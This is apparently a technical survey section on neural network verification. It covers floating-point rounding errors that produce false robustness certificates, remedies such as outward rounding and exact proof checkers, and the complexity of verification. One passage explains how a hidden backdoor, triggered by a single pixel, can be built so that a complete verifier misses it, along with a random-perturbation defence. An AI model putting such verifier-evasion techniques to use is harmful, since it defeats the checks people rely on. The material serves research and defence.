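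## Rounding error in exact methods

Branch and bound and the other exact methods find the true worst case if every calculation is exact. But the network and the verifier normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so most operations introduce a small rounding error. A proof that holds for the network as a mathematical function can therefore fail for the program that runs it. Rounding inside the verifier can also make the proof itself wrong.

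### Sources of error

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries, compute with 32-bit numbers by default. These numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so one rounding can change a result by up to 6 parts in 100 million. For 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 1 part in 10¹⁶.

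Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a network's last layer adds the terms 100, 0.3, −100 and −0.2. The exact sum is 0.1. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 100.3 to 100, reaches 0 after the third term and ends at −0.2. If it adds the two large terms first, they cancel exactly and the result is 0.1. If this sum is the difference between two class scores, the order of addition determines which class the network predicts.

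The example network shows the same effect on a much smaller scale. Its maximum output at ε = 1 is 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3, at the corner (−1, 1). In 64-bit arithmetic, (4.5 − 1.2) − 3.3 gives exactly 0, but (4.5 − 3.3) − 1.2 gives about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the output appears to exceed 3.3 if 3.3 is subtracted first.

Users rarely control the order of floating-point operations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five PyTorch implementations of a convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and found differences in the output of the first layer. They also changed a single pixel by at most a millionth and saw the output change irregularly, although no ReLU changed state. The running network is therefore not exactly piecewise linear. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points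 out that it also has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

Activation functions can lose properties that a proof relies on when their values are rounded. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

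Mixed-integer solvers also introduce error because they accept solutions that violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance. In the big-M encoding, the effect of this tolerance grows with the bounds. Suppose a solver accepts a binary variable of 0.00001 as 0. In the example at ε = 0.5, the constraint y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂ then lets unit 2 output 0.000005 when it should be off, which adds 0.000015 to the network's output. If the bound were a million instead of 0.5, the unit could output 10. This error makes the reported maximum too high. An error that makes it too low is more dangerous, because the search may discard the case that contains the true worst perturbation.

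### False certificates

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate the claims of a nominally complete verifier. They took images that the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had certified, and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They used the verifier to find the allowed image that came closest to changing the prediction, then searched around that image with random pixel changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

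Jia and Rinard tested 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on all five implementations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an allowed image that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had certified that none existed. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked for 25 of 32 images with the Winograd algorithm, a fast way to compute convolutions that has larger rounding errors, but on MNIST it worked for only one image with matrix multiplication on a GPU. These rates do not apply to ordinary certificates, because they had placed the images at the edge of robustness. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN when they were free to choose the network's weights.

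Someone who controls the weights can make the error as large as they like. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around a unit that, for some inputs, adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the 1 is added to either large number first, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it away and the result is 0. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues missed the resulting adversarial examples in every version of this simple network, whether the verifier used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver.

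Zombori and colleagues then used the unit to hide a backdoor in the small digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed an adversarial error of 4.38%. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network shifts its prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so a perturbation well within the radius of 0.1 triggers the shift. The altered network's true adversarial error was 100%, but the verifier again reported 4.38%.

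As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed each weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two large terms then no longer cancel, so the unit either stays off, which disables the backdoor, or has an output large enough for the verifier to detect. In a test where the backdoor still worked after the change, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy did not change. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

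Even a verifier that does no rounding can miss harmful behaviour. A unit that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 can output 1 on one machine and 0 on another, and a designer could make the network behave harmfully only where the result is 0. In real arithmetic the result is always 1, so a correct proof about the real-arithmetic network would not cover that behaviour.

Murray tested how much this matters for ordinary networks, using a formally verified certifier that relies on Lipschitz constants and computes in exact fractions. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates.

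Murray then added a million to the bias of every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. A search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. Similar changes to the other two classifiers gave false certificates for 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

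With normally trained weights, rounding should therefore hardly change the computed value of Δ(ε), and it could mainly make verdicts wrong when they are very close to the threshold. Exact methods are more prone to such errors than Murray's certifier, because they certify inputs right up to the true limit. If the weights come from an untrusted source, a verifier that ignores rounding gives no reliable protection.

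### Safety margins and outward rounding

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough.

A margin gives a guarantee if it comes from a proven limit on the rounding error. For a sum of n products, added in any order, the error is at most about n times the largest relative error of one operation, times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a unit with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of absolute value 0.01, the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is about 784 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 7.84, or 0.0004. The actual error is usually much smaller because the individual rounding errors partly cancel.

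Murray extends this reasoning to whole networks and certifies an input only if the top class's lead exceeds the Lipschitz bound plus the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the ball. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and took milliseconds per input. It lost few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a 64-bit version before deployment recovered most of them. The theory covers only activations that floating-point arithmetic computes exactly, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh.

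Outward rounding keeps the verifier's own bounds valid by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. With three significant digits, an upper bound of 1.2251 becomes 1.23. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical for mixed-integer solvers than exact arithmetic, but every step must use it, including the calculation of the ranges l and u. Some borderline cases will stay undecided. The verifier must also account for rounding when the network runs, so switching the network to the Winograd algorithm or to 16-bit numbers can invalidate the guarantee.

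The allowance for rounding can become so large that a verifier keeps few of its certificates. GPUPoly, which accounts for floating-point error, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's models in 32-bit arithmetic. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU.

### Exact arithmetic and proof certificates

Every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a verifier can represent a trained network exactly. However, the fractions get longer with each layer, because multiplying two 24-digit numbers can produce 48 digits. Murray found exact fractions prohibitively slow for computing the norms of large weight matrices. A 64-bit calculation that tracks its own rounding error was orders of magnitude faster and still never underestimated the norm.

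With a proof certificate, only the final check needs exact arithmetic. A fast solver finds the proof using floating-point numbers, and a separate, simpler program checks it with exact fractions. In the example at ε = 0.5, backward propagation gives a bound of 1.225 when the slope for unit 3 is set to its best value, 0.75. If rounding leads the solver to return 0.7499 instead, the checker computes a bound of 1.22507, which is slightly looser but still proves that the output stays below 2.

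Discarding an impossible case also requires a certificate. If unit 2 is on and unit 3 is off, then

−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0,  −x₂ − 0.2 ≥ 0,  x₁ + 0.5 ≥ 0,

where the last inequality comes from the ball. Adding the three gives −0.2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no input satisfies them all. In general, the certificate lists a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, and is called a Farkas certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes exact checkers for such certificates, so that users do not need to trust the solver. The time to check one grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions, as *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves.

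The complete proof needs a certificate for every case that the search discards, so it can become very long. By contrast, one input is enough to prove that a network is not robust. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that guaranteeing short proofs of robustness would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. If rounding invalidates the certificate for one case, the checker reports the failure, and a slower solver with reliable arithmetic can produce a replacement.

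The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker built into Marabou, a verifier that produces such proofs, uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses arbitrary-precision numbers and is written in a language that allows a formal proof of the checker's correctness. The replacement is slower than the original.

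Exact arithmetic and certificates prove facts about the network as defined in real arithmetic. Applying those facts to the running program also requires a bound on the program's rounding error.

### Verifying the program or quantising the network

Another approach is to verify the network's source code, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, also lacks the implementation details required for such verification.

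Quantisation avoids the problem by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so a program can compute with whole numbers. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers fit in memory. In tenths, the example network's earlier calculation becomes 45 − 12 − 33, which is 0 in any order. Jia and Rinard point out that ordinary floating-point hardware can also run such a network. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.1 and the hardware's error is below 0.05, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

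However, quantisation changes the network, so it may reduce accuracy, and a proof for the original network does not apply to the quantised one. Quantised networks can also be hard to verify, as the results for the binarised traffic-sign classifiers showed.

### The counterexample rule in VNN-COMP 2026

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers count as correct. At ε = 0.5, for instance, the example network's maximum output is 1.0, so the claim that the output stays below 1.00005 is true. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, the point (0.5001, −0.2) would count as a counterexample, because the output there is 1.0001.

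In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification with no tolerance, which rules out this point. Rounding therefore matters when a tool stores an input. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which lies outside a ball of radius 0.1 around zero. Jia and Rinard avoided this problem in their experiments by moving such values to the next number inside the ball.

The organisers then ran the network on the submitted input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct and refuted any claimed proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not refute a claimed proof. The point (0.5, −0.2) in the example is of this second kind, because its output of 1.0 is 0.00005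 below the threshold.

The rule prevents a tolerance from enlarging the input region or overturning a correct proof, and it does not penalise tools for small differences in how they compute the output. But two contradictory answers can still both earn points in a borderline case. The reference run also has rounding errors, so it could refute a proof that is correct in real arithmetic. Using the same software for every check makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid in one implementation and invalid in another.

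Benchmarks with known answers can expose false proofs even when no tool finds a counterexample. One such benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as small ReLU networks, so the correct verdict is known for every instance. The organisers plan to explore using known answers to judge results in future competitions.

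## How computing time grows with input dimension, width and depth

Even with exact arithmetic, an exact method may run out of time before it finds an answer. Better software can handle larger networks, but complexity theory gives strong evidence that every algorithm will run out of time on some ReLU networks. The theory also shows how the number of inputs, the hidden width and the depth each affect computing time.

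### Measures of difficulty

Complexity theorists consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

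In 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, the task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". To prove another problem NP-hard, one shows how to translate any 3-SAT formula into an instance of it.

NP-hardness is defined in terms of total instance size, but a network with five inputs and a million units may be much easier to analyse than one with a million inputs. Parameterized complexity therefore considers how running time depends on one number, such as the input dimension d, separately from instance size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a power of the instance size, where g can be any function and the power does not depend on d. A running time of 2ᵈn², where n is the number of units, has this form, but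 nᵈ does not. For a network with 100 units and 10 inputs, the first is about ten million and the second is 10²⁰.

Evidence against fixed-parameter tractability usually comes from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other. Testing every set of k points in a graph with n points takes time of order nᵏ. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would provide one for the clique problem, with k as the parameter. Researchers consider such an algorithm for the clique problem about as unlikely as a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

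More precise limits follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. If it is true, no algorithm finds cliques of size k in graphs with n vertices in time g(k)·nᵒ⁽ᵏ⁾, so the exponent must grow in proportion to k.

### How a ReLU network encodes a logical formula

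Take the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The number of parts that hold is s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, and one ReLU unit turns this into a truth value:

1 − ReLU(1 − s) = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

Only the assignment (0, 1, 0) makes the clause false. The unit's input is then 1, and the expression is 0. For the other seven assignments, the unit's input is zero or less, and the expression is 1. Summing these expressions over all m clauses gives a network that outputs m exactly when an assignment satisfies the whole formula.

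However, the inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1. Consider the four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". No assignment satisfies all four, but at (0.5, 0.5) every clause has s = 1, so the network outputs 4 as if the formula were satisfiable. Two more units per variable correct this. They compute

|2xᵢ − 1| = ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2xᵢ),

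which is 1 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and smaller in between. With n variables, the total output can now reach m + n only at an assignment that satisfies every clause. For the four clauses above, the threshold is 6 and the maximum is 5.

The network has a single hidden layer of m + 2n units and small whole-number weights. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5). An algorithm that could quickly decide whether the output reaches m + n for some input in this ball could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

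Marro and Lombardi prove the corresponding result for classifiers whose inputs have a fixed number of bits, such as digital images. Two different inputs are then at least some distance μ apart, and the steep ramp

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ

acts as an exact switch from 0 to 1. Applied to z = xᵢ − 0.5, it turns each input into a truth value. Further units compute "and", "or" and "not". (The printed formula for "or" returns 1 even when both inputs are 0, but subtracting 1 inside the switch repairs it.) The classifier assigns class 0 to the centre of the ball, and class 1 to any other input whose truth values satisfy the formula. An adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

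The attack problem is also in NP, because checking a proposed adversarial input only requires measuring its distance from the original and running the network once. Attacking a ReLU classifier is therefore NP-complete. Katz and colleagues showed this in 2017 for general linear properties of ReLU networks, and Marro and Lombardi extended it to adversarial attacks in the ℓ∞ norm and other ℓp norms, with or without a specific target class. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete, because it is the attack problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

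### Attacking a network and training a robust one

An attacker wants to know whether any allowed input changes the class. Someone training a robust network wants to know whether some choice of parameters prevents every such change. The second problem nests one search inside another, because checking each choice of parameters requires ruling out every attack.

Marro and Lombardi prove that finding parameters that make a network robust is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network has to be robust at only one input. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could call a subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly larger than NP. If so, robust training is harder in the worst case than attacking. The proof again translates a logical formula into a network, but represents some of the formula's variables as parameters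 and the others as inputs.

The Σ₂ᴾ-hardness result depends on restricting the network's parameters. Without a restriction, finding robust parameters would be trivial, because a network whose weights are all zero assigns every input to the same class and is perfectly robust. The theorem therefore includes a rule for which parameters are valid, and the proof uses a rule that forces the adjustable ones to be 0 or 1. In practice, the network must instead classify accurately, and the proof does not show that the problem remains Σ₂ᴾ-hard under that requirement.

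Both theorems also concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm is likely to work for all networks, but a particular network may still be easy to attack or to make robust. Marro and Lombardi build their networks to represent formulas, without considering whether training would produce such networks. They note that average-case results would need assumptions about the training data and are very difficult to prove.

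Marro and Lombardi still think the asymmetry helps explain why attacks so often break new defences. In logic, problems with two nested searches are much harder in practice than plain satisfiability problems, and Marro and Lombardi conjecture that the same is true of neural networks. The argument is plausible but rests on an analogy. They also list simpler advantages of attackers, who can study the finished model and concentrate on one input at a time, while defenders must protect a large part of the input space without losing much accuracy.

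A defence that acts while the network is in use can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, for example, runs an exact attack of radius ε on every input it receives and flags the input if the attack succeeds. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to an input x′ that the network assigns to another class, then x lies within ε of x′, so the attack on x′ succeeds and Counter-Attack flags x′. To avoid being flagged, the attacker must find a misclassified input that is more than ε from x and is itself robust at ε. That problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, whereas the defence only has to solve an NP-hard problem. Even so, solving an NP-hard problem for every input takes a lot of computation, and Marro and Lombardi expect the defence to be easy to fool when the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

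### Few inputs and one hidden layer

The 3-SAT construction needs one input per variable, so it does not show that the problem is hard for networks with few inputs. With one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, enumeration takes time of order nᵈ, which is polynomial for each fixed d. But Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the exponent must depend on d.

They translate a version of the clique problem in which each point of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique with one point of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of the input selects a point. Suppose the points have the following numbers:

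- colour 1: points 1 and 2
- colour 2: points 4 and 8
- colour 3: point 13

The graph connects 1 with 4, 1 with 13, 4 with 13, and 2 with 8. The numbers come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two selected numbers identifies the pair.

For each point a, three ReLU units form a narrow spike:

ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1).

This spike is 1 at x = a and 0 wherever x is more than 1/8 away. Each connected pair has a similar spike that depends on the sum of two inputs. For example, the pair 1 and 4 has a spike where x₁ + x₂ = 5. At the input (1, 4, 13), each of the three points contributes 1, and so does each of the three connections, at the sums 5, 14 and 17. The output is 6, the highest possible value. If the graph did not connect 4 with 13, no input would give more than 5.

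The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a clique of size k exists and at least 1 lower if not. The network has one hidden layer and d = k inputs. A fixed-parameter algorithm for finding its maximum would therefore also detect cliques, so the problem is W[1]-hard in d. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than d, such as √d. An algorithm running in time of order n^(d/2) remains possible, and Froese and colleagues list this as an open question.

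They count the output as a layer, so their "2-layer" network has one hidden layer. With h hidden layers, the problem is W[h]-hard. Researchers believe that the classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain increasingly difficult problems.

The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. In the example, subtracting 5 from the output makes the maximum 1 with a clique and at most 0 without one, so an algorithm that found the maximum over a box to within any constant factor could distinguish the two cases. This argument doesn't apply directly to the worst-case output change, because subtracting a constant leaves Δ(ε) the same. Adding a second hidden layer with a single ReLU, which sets every negative output to zero, extends the argument to Δ(ε). If the output at the starting point is zero, Δ(ε) is then positive exactly when a clique exists.

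The problem also stays hard when the network is sparse and its weights are small. Each hidden unit in the clique network depends on only one or two inputs, and the weights and biases grow only polynomially with the size of the graph.

### Lipschitz constants

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, is as hard as computing its largest output. Froese and colleagues credit Virmaux and Scaman with a 2018 proof that finding the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis later showed that even approximating the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. Froese and colleagues extend the hardness of exact computation to all ℓp norms and prove that, for one hidden layer, exact computation is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. For two hidden layers, they prove that approximating the Lipschitz constant within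 any constant factor is also W[1]-hard.

These constructions rely on output weights of both signs, because a spike needs units that cancel each other. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the units cannot cancel in this way and the output is a convex function of the input. The largest decrease within a ball is easy to compute, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. How hard it is to compute the largest increase and the steepest slope depends on the norm.

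Removing the biases from the example network and changing its last output weight from −1 to 1 gives the convex network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + 3 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂).

The units contribute the vectors (1, 0), (−3, 3) and (0, 1) to the gradient when they are on. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. Here the longest sum is (−3, 3) + (0, 1) = (−3, 4), with length 5. Including (1, 0) would shorten it to (−2, 4), with length about 4.47.

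This number also determines the worst-case output change from the origin. The network has no biases, so its output is zero at the origin and changes at a constant rate along every ray. The largest rise over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε is therefore 5ε. For the other norms, one maximises a different measure of the same sums.

| Norm of the perturbation | Quantity to maximise over subsets | Value in the example | Difficulty for convex networks |
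|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest absolute coordinate | 4 | polynomial time |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute coordinates | 7 | 2ᵈ times a polynomial |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 5 | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d |

The ℓ1 case is easy because one can treat each coordinate separately. For the second coordinate, the contributions are 0, 3 and 1, and the positive ones add up to 4. For the ℓ∞ norm, one tries every combination of signs for the coordinates. With signs (−, +), the contributions are −1, 6 and 1, and the positive ones add up to 7. Froese and colleagues prove that both methods work for input-convex networks of any depth, with linear programs replacing the sums.

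The Euclidean length does not split this way. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove their hardness result for convex networks with one hidden layer, even when every output weight is 1 and every hidden unit has at most nine nonzero weights, all whole numbers. Froese and colleagues report that other researchers independently proved W[1]-hardness at about the same time, including for the other ℓp norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

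For convex networks with one hidden layer, approximation helps if a moderate error is acceptable. An earlier randomised method finds the ℓ2 constant within a relative error η in time that grows like (1 + 2/η)ᵈ, multiplied by a polynomial. For a fixed η, this is fixed-parameter tractable. High accuracy still takes a long time. With 10 inputs, halving a small error multiplies the time by roughly a thousand (2¹⁰). Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, the power of 1/η in the running time of any deterministic algorithm must depend on the number of inputs.

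### Deep and narrow networks

A network with one input and one hidden layer is easy to analyse because n units divide the line into at most n + 1 pieces. Additional layers can multiply the number of pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that finding the maximum is NP-hard for a single input if the depth is unlimited. In their network, the input is a number with many digits, each representing one choice, and the first layers extract the digits one at a time.

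For a network with input dimension d and h hidden layers of width n, enumeration takes time of order n to the power hd. Froese and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent from the product hd to something like the sum h + d. Width matters much less because it appears only in the base. For example, doubling the width of a network with one hidden layer and three inputs multiplies this bound by eight.

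*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete for deep networks even with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. At width 1 it takes polynomial time, because each layer applies a monotonic function to a single number, so the output reaches its extremes at the ends of the input interval. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 remains unknown.

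The proof stores an assignment of true and false values in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, (true, false, true) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. Codes starting with 1 are below 0.5, and codes starting with 3 are at least 0.75. This gap allows a continuous function to read the first digit, which would be impossible with ordinary binary digits.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, but a verifier has to consider them all. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a subnetwork of width 2 and apply it once per variable. Its final output is zero only very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes. The remaining layers check the clauses one at a time, so the depth grows with the length of the formula while the width stays at 4. If only valid codes count as inputs, width 3 is enough for NP-completeness.

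*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a network of width 4 that receives its own output as its next input, like a controller that acts repeatedly on a system. The paper shows that such a network can simulate any computer program, and examines whether it can reach a forbidden region from some allowed starting point.

The difficulty depends on how the question limits the number of steps. If the limit is at most polynomial in the size of the description, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written as an ordinary decimal number, about 30 digits are enough to specify 10³⁰ steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

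Limiting the width alone therefore does not guarantee fast verification. But these constructions need exact arithmetic with many digits, and later layers can magnify a tiny input change exponentially. A 32-bit number holds only about 12 base-4 digits, enough for 12 logical variables. If the network has one input, a program could also test every 32-bit value between 0 and 1, since there are only about a billion. The theorems treat networks as mathematical functions, and are less informative about a narrow one-input network running on ordinary hardware.

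### Why many trained networks are easier

Counting only the unstable units gives a better bound. With k unstable units there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, so finding the worst case is fixed-parameter tractable in k. This bound does not help with the 3-SAT network when each clause contains three different variables, because every hidden unit is then unstable. In trained networks k can be a small share of the units, as in the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in seconds, which had 121 unstable units.

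Searching through 2¹²¹ patterns would still be infeasible, but the solver succeeded because bounds on the output ruled out nearly all of them at once. The bounds are tighter when fewer units are unstable, because the relaxation introduces error only at unstable units.

Even small networks can be hard to verify, depending partly on how they were trained. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on such networks, the exact solver did not prove an optimum for about 12% of the digit images and 16% of the colour images.

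Froese and colleagues know of no natural condition that guarantees that a network's linear pieces are few and easy to list. They also consider it unclear whether networks trained on real data would satisfy such a condition. They suggest training networks specifically so that they can be verified efficiently, or using architectures such as input-convex networks.

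## How hidden width affects the worst case

Wider networks usually take longer to verify, but widening a hidden layer need not change the worst case at all. Take a hidden unit with output weight c and replace it with k copies, each with the original input weights and bias and an output weight of c/k. At every input, the copies together contribute exactly what the original unit did. In the example network, splitting unit 2 into three copies gives

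f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2).

The hidden layer now has five units instead of three, but Δ(1) is still 3.0 and the minimum distortion for a threshold of 2 is still 0.74.

A wide network can compute every function that a narrower one can. Among networks that fit some data equally well, increasing the width therefore cannot raise the smallest achievable worst case, nor can it lower the largest, because extra units can also make the function steeper. Width affects the worst case of a trained network only by changing which function training finds.

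After one gradient step at the same learning rate, the split network and the original generally compute different functions. Each copy of unit 2 has a third of the original output weight, so its input weights move a third as far as the original unit's. Each of the three output weights moves as far as the original would have, so their sum moves three times as far.

### Random networks

Researchers can calculate the effect of width most easily in a network that has not yet been trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study one hidden layer of n units with random weights:

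f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x).

Each aⱼ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The d coordinates of each wⱼ come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so wⱼ has length about 1. The input has length √d, as it would if its coordinates were all about 1 in size. Each unit then receives a number of typical size 1.

The output is a sum of n terms with random signs, multiplied by 1/√n. Because the terms partly cancel, the sum grows only like √n, and the factor 1/√n removes that growth, as it does for the gradient. For ReLU units, the output's typical size and the gradient's typical length are both about 0.71 at any width.

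If the network were linear, the distance from x to the nearest sign change would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is typically around 1. The input has length √d, so the perturbation would be about 1/√d of the input's length, or about 4% for a 784-pixel image and 0.3% for the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16.

This estimate requires the gradient to stay almost constant along the step. A fixed perturbation of length 1 at right angles to a 784-dimensional input switches the state of only about 1.1% of the ReLU units. But an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so it might switch unusually many. Bubeck and colleagues rule this out by covering the ball with a fine grid and adding up the small probabilities that the gradient changes much at any grid point. They conclude that a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with high probability. More units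 require a finer grid, so the proof works only up to a certain width.

For ReLU networks, the same adversarial direction works for almost any input. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, half of each active unit's slope comes from the linear term z/2. Summed over all units, these linear terms have gradient (1/(2√n)) Σ aⱼwⱼ, which does not depend on x. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along this vector could replace the gradient step in their proof.

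*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to several hidden layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends it to convolutional networks, where width is the number of channels (values computed at each image position). The second paper proves that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. Earlier work on convolutional networks had no width restriction but required larger perturbations and did not show how to find them.

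| Source | Random network | Condition on width | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth activation | at least a constant, and less than exponential in d | one |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | at least of order (log d)⁶, and well below exp(d^0.24) | one |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | narrowest layer, counting the input, at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | any fixed number |
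| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation | channels must not increase too much from layer to layer | any fixed number |

These conditions describe what happens as networks grow very large. With 784 inputs and every unspecified constant set to 1, the ReLU theorem for one hidden layer would require at least 88,000 units and at most 26, which no network can satisfy. The multi-layer proof raises a logarithm to the power 240 for each hidden layer, which already gives a 198-digit number for 784 inputs. The theorems explain why small perturbations work, but evidence for networks of practical size has to come from experiments.

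The upper limit on width seems to come from the proof method. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) report in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that later work removed all width restrictions for fully connected networks. Depth, however, is a real limitation. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows like a power of d, a random ReLU network can be almost constant and so have no adversarial examples. They do not know how sensitivity changes as depth increases toward that point.

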